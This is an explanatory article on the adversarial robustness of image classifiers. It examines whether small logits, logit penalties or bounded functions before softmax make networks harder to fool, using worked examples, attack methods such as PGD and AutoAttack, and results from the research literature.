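# Logit Size and Adversarial Robustness: Logit Regularisation and Bounded Functions Before Softmax

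## Classifiers, logits and adversarial attacks

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images have almost none unless their designers take special measures. In one test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits got only 6.4% right after a simple attack shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

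Several proposed defences act on the network's *logits*, the scores it computes just before converting them into probabilities. Some change the training loss or the labels so that the logits stay small. Others pass the logits through a function with a fixed maximum and minimum. Both approaches assume that logit size is related to how easily an attacker can change the network's answer, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

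### From logits to a loss

For each input, a classifier computes one logit zₖ for every class k, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes makes the results add up to 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which compares them with a target tₖ for each class:

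L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

The target is normally a one-hot label, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Every term in the loss except the one for the true class is then zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) use the same definitions in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*.

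Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a cat:

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | One-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

The loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If the photograph had shown a dog, the same logits would have given a loss of 1.41. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change any probability, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the cat's probability to 0.867 and cuts the loss to 0.14, though the answer is still "cat". Rescaling the logits therefore changes the loss. It doesn't change the classifier's decision on any image, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

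### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is an altered image x′ that the classifier puts in a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that still has valid pixel values. In the cat example, an alteration that moved the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.4, 1.5, 0.1) would change the predicted class from cat to dog, since dog would then have the highest score.

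The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on logits measures distance in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change every pixel value by the full budget at once, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values.

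Most of the results come from two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and its usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large budget, but the digits stay legible because their pixels are nearly all black or white. A budget above 0.5 would be meaningless, as Mądry and colleagues note, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Its usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, a change that people hardly notice.

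Some papers use different budgets or pixel scales. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and allows twice the usual change on CIFAR-10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) rounds 8/255 to 0.031, which Croce and Hein list as a separate budget.

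| Work | Dataset | Budget as printed | Budget on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | MNIST | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.0314 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.0627 |
| Kanai and colleagues, test of logit norms | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.0157 |

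Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack budget. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier at two budgets and found that it still classified 47.97% of images correctly at 4/255 but only 9.92% at 8/255. A robustness figure therefore means little without its budget, and figures measured at different budgets are not comparable.

### How attacks search for a change

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute how its loss changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output, which may be the score of every class or just the top-scoring class. Some black-box attackers build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also fool the real one.

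Attacks can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong class, or targeted, succeeding only with a particular one. The untargeted goal is easier to meet, but running a targeted attack against many wrong classes in turn can work better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs of their own attack beat five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

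1. Start at the clean image or, more often, at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move equally far.
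4. Project the result back into the permitted region: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, or out of the valid pixel range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of iterations.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one iteration is

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

A random restart runs the procedure again from a new starting point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run changes the class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the 6.4% above, is the simplest form of PGD and takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

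Measured accuracy depends on these settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked one robust MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and measured 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 iterations, 91.8% with 100 iterations, and 89.3% with 100 iterations and 20 restarts. A high iteration count does not guarantee a strong attack, however. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, and that the outcome depends heavily on the step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

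PGD depends on informative gradients, and some defences make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Testers therefore also use attacks that need no gradients from the model. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. It nudges all pixels back and forth in random directions and estimates the slope of the loss from the differences in output. The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolours randomly placed squares of the image, using smaller squares as the search goes on, and keeps a change only if the class scores move closer to an error.

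### Training on attacked images

Standard training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the label of image x, and δ is the change to the image. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimise that maximum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD. At each training step, the trainer uses PGD to attack the current batch of images, then trains the network on the attacked versions with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with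 a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale.

To test whether PGD was good enough for the inner problem, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and requires more computation. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training but 87.3% with adversarial training, which gave it 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, put the training time at 10 to 100 times that of standard training when the attacks are strong. This explains much of the interest in logits, since penalising their size adds almost no computation.

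TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a named attack. An attack can fail on an image because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists and the attack missed it. Robust accuracy counts both cases in the classifier's favour, so true robustness can be lower than the measured figure but never higher. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate. A larger test set makes an estimate of clean accuracy more precise, but it does not correct for a weak attack.

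Testers should therefore judge a defence by the lowest accuracy over all attacks, and should combine attacks image by image. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to do this. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD, Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and it counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. Results can differ widely between attacks, as they did for one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a developer-reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. At ε = 0.031, FAB did not fool it on any image, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks combined reduced it to 18.50%.

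That case is extreme, but AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 defended models without random components, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points at 8/255, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is some evidence for their conjecture about PGD.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound by showing that no permitted change alters the answer on a given share of images. Mosbach and colleagues point out that such bounds are usually too small to be useful unless the network was trained to raise them. With such training, the upper and lower bounds can nearly meet. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein measured an upper bound of 93.96%, against a proven lower bound of 93.32%.

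On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is still well below clean accuracy. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Perfect robustness is probably impossible at this perturbation size, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%.

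### Do small logits protect or expose?

There are two opposing views of how logit size affects a classifier's robustness to attacks like these. According to the small-logit hypothesis, which Kanai and colleagues adopt, a classifier is harder to fool when its logits have a small norm, meaning a small overall size. The opposite view, that small logits make a classifier easier to fool, is based on the logit gap, which is the difference between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The smaller the gap, the less an attacker has to change to make another class's logit the highest. In the cat example, the L2 norm of the logits is about 2.24 and the gap is 1, and halving all the logits would halve both. Shafahi and colleagues call a larger gap the most obvious route to robustness, but they found that adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool while shrinking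 both the logits and the gap, which the gap alone cannot explain.

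## Logit size, logit gap and the distance to an error

A classifier's logits can be small in three different senses:

- The *logit norm* measures how far the logits are from zero. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among them.
- The *spread* measures how far the logits are from each other. A simple version is the highest logit minus the lowest.
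- The *logit gap*, as before, involves only the true class and its closest rival.

The photograph of a cat shows how these can come apart:

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Spread | Gap | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.24 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 10.49 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2, 1, −9 | 9.27 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.731 |
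| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.367 |

The first three rows differ only by a constant, so their probabilities are identical, although their norms differ by a factor of up to seven. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a related result that when one network learns to copy another's probabilities, even perfect copying determines its logits only up to a shared constant.

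For K classes, the squared L2 norm of the logits is K times the square of the average logit, plus the sum of the squared distances from that average. For the logits 7, 6 and 5, this is 3 × 36 + 2 = 110. Only the second term, here 2, affects the softmax probabilities. A training penalty on the norm can therefore push the average logit to zero without changing any prediction.

A small norm forces a small gap, because the gap is at most √2 times the L2 norm and at most twice the L-infinity norm. Logits with a large norm can still have a small gap, as with 100, 99 and 98, where the gap is 1. The two views of small logits lead to opposite predictions when the norm is reduced enough to shrink the gap as well.

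### From a gap to a distance

The gap is in units of logits, whereas an attacker's budget is in units of pixel values. Converting one into the other requires the rate at which changes to the pixels close the gap. Shafahi and colleagues derive a simple estimate by assuming that the logits change linearly with the pixels:

1. Let z_y be the logit of the true class. Its gradient ∇z_y holds one slope for each pixel value. After a small change δ to the image, the logit is about z_y + δᵀ∇z_y, where the second term is the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. The same holds for the logit z_j of a wrong class j.
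2. The classifier prefers class j once z_y + δᵀ∇z_y < z_j + δᵀ∇z_j. With g = ∇z_y − ∇z_j, this becomes z_y − z_j < −δᵀg.
3. The attacker can move each pixel value by at most ε. Moving pixel i by the full amount against the sign of gᵢ takes ε|gᵢ| off the gap, and no permitted move takes off more. The best change is therefore δ = −ε · sign(g), which is an FGSM step aimed at the gap.
4. Added up over all pixels, this change lowers the gap by ε‖g‖₁. The L1 norm ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, is the *gradient gap*.

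The answer changes when ε exceeds

ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

or, in words, the logit gap divided by the gradient gap.

Suppose an image has a gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200. The estimated distance to an error is 4/200 = 0.02, or about 5/255. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a gradient gap of 200 means an average slope of 0.065 per pixel value. Moving one pixel value by 0.02 therefore reduces the gap by about 0.0013 on average, while moving all 3,072 by that amount can reduce it by the full 4.

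With more than two classes, the attacker can choose the wrong class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient gap, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. If the "dog" logit is 1 below the "cat" logit, with a gradient gap of 50, the distance to "dog" is 0.02. If the "ship" logit is 2 below the "cat" logit, with a gradient gap of 200, the distance to "ship" is only 0.01.

The gradient gap can be small because both logits respond weakly to the pixels, or because they respond strongly but in the same way. Shafahi and colleagues call the second case gradient coherence. Any pixel change that lowers the cat's logit then also lowers the dog's, so the attacker gains little.

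### Three ways to shrink the logits

For the same image, which starts with a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200, making the logits smaller can leave the distance to an error unchanged, increase it or reduce it. The confidence column gives the probability of the true class when there are only two classes.

| Change | Gap | Gradient gap | Estimated distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
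| None | 4 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| All logits multiplied by 0.1 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Gradient gap falls more than the gap | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Gap falls more than the gradient gap | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Multiplying every logit by 0.1 also multiplies the logit gaps and slopes by 0.1, so the attacker needs exactly the same change to the input as before. The classifier appears far less confident, but at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.031, the attacker succeeds in both cases.

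In the third row, the logit gap is half what it was, but an attack with that budget can no longer cause an error. Adversarial training shifts networks in this direction. In the last row, a change of less than 3/255 is enough to cause an error. Neither the logit gap nor the confidence correctly ranks the four cases by their distance to an error.

### How well the estimate predicts robustness

Shafahi and colleagues tested the ratio by calculating it for the test images of four networks. They used how often it exceeded the budget as the predicted accuracy, and compared this with the accuracy they measured under two attacks, one on the cross-entropy loss and one on the logits.

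| Network | Budget | Predicted | Measured, attack on loss | Measured, attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, standard training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is within 1.3 percentage points of both measurements. This match is weak evidence that the estimate holds for stronger attacks, because the paper lists the same two measured values elsewhere for FGSM. FGSM is a single-step attack and, like the estimate, uses the gradient only at the clean image. Under 20-step PGD, which is stronger, the same network classified 45.84% of images correctly when the attack targeted the loss and 46.90% when it targeted the logits. The linear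 estimate was therefore eight or nine percentage points too high for PGD.

On MNIST the estimate was too pessimistic by almost 39 points, although Shafahi and colleagues call it "a good ballpark approximation" even after adversarial training. A stronger attack does not explain the difference, since the network still reached 93.20% and 93.9% under 40-step PGD. One likely cause is that the budget is nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10, so the slopes can change more along the way. Another is that the formula ignores the valid pixel range. A black or white MNIST pixel can move in only one direction, so the estimate includes changes that the attacker is not allowed to make.

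The ratio is therefore a good guide to which quantities matter, and a rougher one to how many images will survive an attack.

### One increasing function for every logit

Shrinking a trained classifier's logits need not make it more robust, and showing this requires no linear approximation. Suppose we shrink them by replacing each logit zₖ with h(zₖ), where h is the same strictly increasing function for every class. Because h preserves the order of the logits, the new classifier gives the same answer as the old one on every image, clean or altered. Every adversarial example for the old classifier therefore also fools the new one, and each image's distance to the nearest error is unchanged.

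Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are simple examples of such a function. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to between −1 and 1. It turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 0.96, 0.76 and 0 and cuts their L2 norm from 2.24 to 1.23. Other choices of h can make the norm arbitrarily small. Small logits alone therefore cannot make a classifier hard to fool. Kanai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about plain scaling from their experiments with tanh.

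The argument applies only to a model that has already been trained, because a function used during training changes the weights the network learns. It also concerns only whether adversarial examples exist, and rescaling can still affect whether a given attack finds them.

Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the gap-to-gradient ratio, but a curved function can distort it. Suppose two classes have logits of 3 and −1, and the attacker can lower the first and raise the second at a steady rate of 100 each per unit of pixel change. The gap is 4, the gradient gap is 200, and the two logits meet at 0.02. Applying tanh to both logits reduces the gap to 1.76, but tanh is almost flat at 3, so the gradient gap falls proportionally further, to 43. The ratio's estimate of the distance doubles to 0.041, although the logits still meet at 0.02. A higher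 ratio at the clean image therefore does not prove better robustness when such a function comes before softmax.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The weakness of the estimate is that it uses slopes at a single point. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, remove it by using the largest gradient gap anywhere within a distance R of the image. Let c be the class that the classifier predicts. In the L-infinity norm, their theorem guarantees that no change δ alters the answer if ‖δ‖∞ is at most R and also at most

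min over j ≠ c of [ (z_c − z_j) / max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ R of ‖∇z_c(x′) − ∇z_j(x′)‖₁ ]

The proof follows the straight line from the clean image to the altered one. At each point on the line, the logit gap shrinks at a rate of at most ‖δ‖∞ times the gradient gap at that point. If the gradient gap never exceeds some number G, the logit gap shrinks by at most ‖δ‖∞ × G in total, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖∞ × G is less than the original logit gap.

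The guarantee cannot exceed R, but a larger R may include steep regions that lower the guarantee even though the attacker never needs to cross them. Suppose the logit gap is 4 and the largest gradient gap is 250 within a distance of 0.01, 260 within 0.015 and 400 within 0.02. The three guarantees are then 0.01, 0.015 and 0.01, so the middle radius is best. The earlier linear estimate, which used the gradient gap of 200 at the image itself, was 0.02.

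The theorem also covers other norms. When distance is measured in the p-norm, the gradient is measured in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the L2 norm is paired with itself. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals the gap-to-gradient ratio exactly. The original proof requires smooth logits, which excludes the many networks built from ReLU units, because a ReLU's output has a kink at zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to these networks.

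The difficulty lies in finding the largest gradient gap. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out bounds on it for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for neural networks with one hidden layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made the calculation feasible for large networks by using a single number for all images. This is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the logit vector can change per unit of change in the image. With both changes measured in the L2 norm, no change to the image can cause an error if its L2 norm is smaller than

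(logit gap) / (√2 · L)

The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the true logit falls and its rival rises by the same amount. If the logit vector moves a distance d, each of these two logits moves by d/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which √2 becomes the q-th root of 2. When the input and logit changes are both measured in the L-infinity norm, the certificate is the gap divided by 2L, since each logit can then move by L times the budget.

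Rescaling does not affect any of these certificates, because it multiplies the gap and the Lipschitz constant L by the same number. For the same reason, limiting the logits alone is not enough to ensure robustness. Logits between −1 and 1 can still jump from one end of that range to the other over a tiny distance, which makes L huge. Unlimited logits do not prove that a classifier is vulnerable, either. Kanai and colleagues show that logits with no finite Lipschitz constant are optimal for standard training, but they add that the gaps on the training images are also infinite.

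### How tight the guarantees are

A single constant for all images is convenient but crude. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, so the sharp transitions determine the global constant, which applies even to images far from them. In their experiments, local bounds on the slopes were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They also prefer to bound the difference between two logits rather than each logit separately. Adding the same steep function of the image to every logit raises L but leaves all decisions and gradient gaps unchanged.

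The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the layers' constants, but the product tends to be far too large. On a small network with standard training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median L2 distance of 0.012, while the median adversarial change that an attack found was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the difference came from their bound on L, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

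Their solution was to add √2 · c · L to every wrong logit during training, where c is the distance they wanted to certify. The network's answer then counted as right only if the correct logit exceeded every other logit by at least that amount. The median certified distance rose to 1.02, and the adversarial changes found by the attack were typically only 1.72 times as large as the certified distance. In the L-infinity norm, however, a certified distance of 1.02 covers a budget of only about 0.036.

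Later work builds networks whose L is at most 1 by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports such a network with 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a proof of robustness for 81.7% of test images at an L2 distance of 36/255. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, its two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same distance. These results are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, because an L2 distance of 36/255 allows a change of only 0.65/255 to each value when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally.

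A value of L that is too low also makes a certificate's guarantee false. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### When the gap alone is informative

The logit gaps of two models are a poor guide to which is more robust. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 at the image, but the gap fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified distance of about 0.24 for the same image.

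Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large gap and an arbitrarily small loss at a point while its Lipschitz constant around that point is arbitrarily large. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying the logits of any linear classifier by a large enough number meets all three conditions on an image it classifies correctly, without bringing the nearest error any closer. A large Lipschitz constant is a danger only when it is large relative to the gap.

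Within a single robust model, the logit gap is a much better guide to the distance to an error. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) examined 32 robustly trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each model, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the gap separating a test image's top two logits and the image's distance to the nearest change of class, estimated with the FAB attack. This correlation is 1 when the two quantities put the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models. This is what the gap-to-gradient ratio would predict if the gradient gap varied less from image to image than the logit gap.

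The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and both were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the nearest error directly. Despite its weak correlation, the model with 0.43 had the third highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, 63.89% at 8/255.

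## Two opposite hypotheses about small logits

The small-logit hypothesis links small logits to robustness, while the opposite hypothesis links small logit gaps to vulnerability. The argument for small logits, pieced together from Kanai and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Standard training pushes the logits towards infinity, because cross-entropy with one-hot labels has no minimum at finite logits.
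2. A network with infinite logits has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a tiny change to an image could change its logits enormously.
3. Adversarial training, which does make networks robust, also makes their logits smaller, and stronger training attacks make them smaller still.
4. Shrinking the logits directly should therefore give some of the same robustness without the cost of generating attacks.

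The first three steps are largely correct, but the fourth does not follow from them.

### Why cross-entropy favours infinite logits

With a one-hot label and true class t, the cross-entropy loss on an image is

L = log( 1 + Σ exp(z_m − z_t) ), summed over the wrong classes m

Every term in the sum is positive when the logits are finite, so the loss never reaches zero. A larger gap always lowers the loss. In a ten-class network whose nine wrong logits are equal, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.059 and a gap of 10 gives 0.0004.

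Kanai and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy with one-hot labels, at least one of the optimal logits is infinite. Their proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p_t − 1 for the true class and p_m for a wrong class m. At a minimum all these slopes are zero, so the true class has a probability of exactly 1 and every wrong class exactly 0. Softmax gives class m a probability of zero only if exp(z_m) is zero, which requires z_m to be minus infinity.

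The theorem assumes that identical images have identical labels, that the network can produce any logits for each training image, and that training reaches the minimum on every image at once. Kanai and colleagues call this a strong assumption but consider it useful because large networks can fit almost anything. The theorem does not cover images outside the training set.

Real training stops at finite logits, partly because the gap grows so slowly. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) calculated the growth for a simplified problem in which training moves one image's logits directly, starting from zero. After a long training time t, the gap is roughly log(Kwt), where K is the number of classes and w is the image's weight in the loss, so a gap of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long to reach as a gap of 10. Growth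 slows because the push on the logits is proportional to the remaining error, which shrinks exponentially as the gap widens.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, add that the usual optimisers do not easily push logits to extreme values and that 32-bit rounding helps to hide the problem. When they used second-order optimisers with 64-bit numbers, the logits diverged as the theory predicts. They also trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way and tracked the spectral norm of its weights, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input. The norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs (passes through the training set), while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Training therefore does push logits to grow, although they never become infinite in practice.

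The theorem is about the gaps between logits, because the loss depends only on these differences. The opposite hypothesis also has a problem, since standard training constantly widens the gaps yet produces networks with almost no robustness.

### Infinite logits need not mean fragile decisions

The second step follows from the theorem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so with a finite Lipschitz constant C, their logits can differ by at most C. But at the optimum, the "cat" logit is minus infinity for a photograph of a dog and not for one of a cat, so no finite C is large enough. For networks that only approach the optimum, Béthune and colleagues prove that as the average training loss tends to zero, the Lipschitz constant tends to infinity, at least one weight matrix grows without limit, and the predicted probabilities approach 0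 or 1.

This does not show that the network is easy to fool, as Kanai and colleagues acknowledge, because the gaps on the training images are infinite as well. A finite example makes the point clearer. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 0.5 apart, and each has a gap of 10:

- Between the two photographs, the cat logit minus the dog logit must change from 10 to −10, a change of 20.
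- Each logit can change by at most 0.5 times the Lipschitz constant L, so their difference can change by at most L. Therefore L must be at least 20.
- The certified distance, which is the gap divided by 2L, is then at most 10/40 = 0.25, or half the distance between the photographs.

If training raises both gaps to 1,000, L must rise to at least 2,000. The upper limit on the certified distance is still 0.25, because the slopes need to grow only in proportion to the gaps.

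Béthune and colleagues also give an example with infinite logits and perfect robustness, although they use it to make a different point. The training set has two inputs, the numbers −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The classifier labels each input x by the sign of a score Wx. Training increases W forever, so the score and its slope both tend to infinity, but the boundary between the classes stays at 0, as far from both inputs as it can be.

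The second step still gives a reason for concern. Kanai and colleagues argue that the outputs of such a steep function are hard to anticipate on attacked images, which are not in the training set. They also correctly point out that a finite Lipschitz constant requires finite logits. But every conventional network with finite weights already has both, so finite logits do not distinguish robust networks from fragile ones and are not sufficient for robustness.

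### What adversarial training does to logits and slopes

Shafahi and colleagues provide the evidence for the third step. They compared the logits of networks trained without attacks, with weak attacks and with strong ones. On MNIST, the weak attack used two PGD steps of size 0.2 and the strong one used 40 steps of size 0.01, both with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the weak attack used two steps of size 5 and the strong one used seven steps of size 2, both with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training made the logits smaller, and training with the strong attack reduced them more than training with the weak one.

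The logit gap between the true class and the other classes also shrank, by more than the general reduction in logit size could explain. But the gradient gap shrank far more, so the estimated distance to an error, which is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, increased. On MNIST, the gradients of different logits also became slightly more alike. The improvement in this comparison therefore came from the smaller gradient gap, despite the smaller logit gap.

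Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller because adversarial training makes the network's task harder and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes. If a two-class network can be right only 80% of the time on images that look alike to it, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If it can be right 99% of the time, the best gap is about 4.6. On this account, small logits are a by-product of uncertainty, and forcing them down directly might produce small logits without that uncertainty.

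Shafahi and colleagues were more hopeful. Adversarial training did not reduce the gradients without also reducing the logit gap, so they suspected a link and asked whether shrinking the logits would shrink the gradients. Their own results show that it does not reliably do so. On MNIST, they trained three networks with label smoothing alone, each at a different strength, and all three had a clean accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. Logit squeezing alone also gave 0.00%, though that network's clean accuracy was only 64%. Both methods did much better when the training images had random noise added.

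Kanai and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 4/255, networks trained with various logit constraints had almost no robust accuracy under PGD once the average logit norm exceeded about seven. This fits the small-logit hypothesis but is again a correlation. They suggest that penalising logits could help if it also lowers the Lipschitz constant, but they do not settle why small logits would improve robustness.

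### The right sizes in the wrong places

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) studied what else adversarial training changes in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. After 40 epochs of adversarial training, the networks had 74.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% accuracy under two versions of Auto-PGD at 8/255. Standard training gave 94.5% and 0.00%.

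The robust networks' highest logits were much smaller on average. The gap between their two highest logits was most often close to zero and rarely more than five. Yet within these networks, images with larger gaps were much more likely to survive the attack.

The link between robustness and small logits also weakened during training. Late in the 200 epochs, the robust networks' logits on the training images grew about as large as those of standard networks, yet the networks stayed robust. Their logit gaps on test images remained small. Robustness therefore does not require small logits on the training images, which are the images a logit penalty normally acts on.

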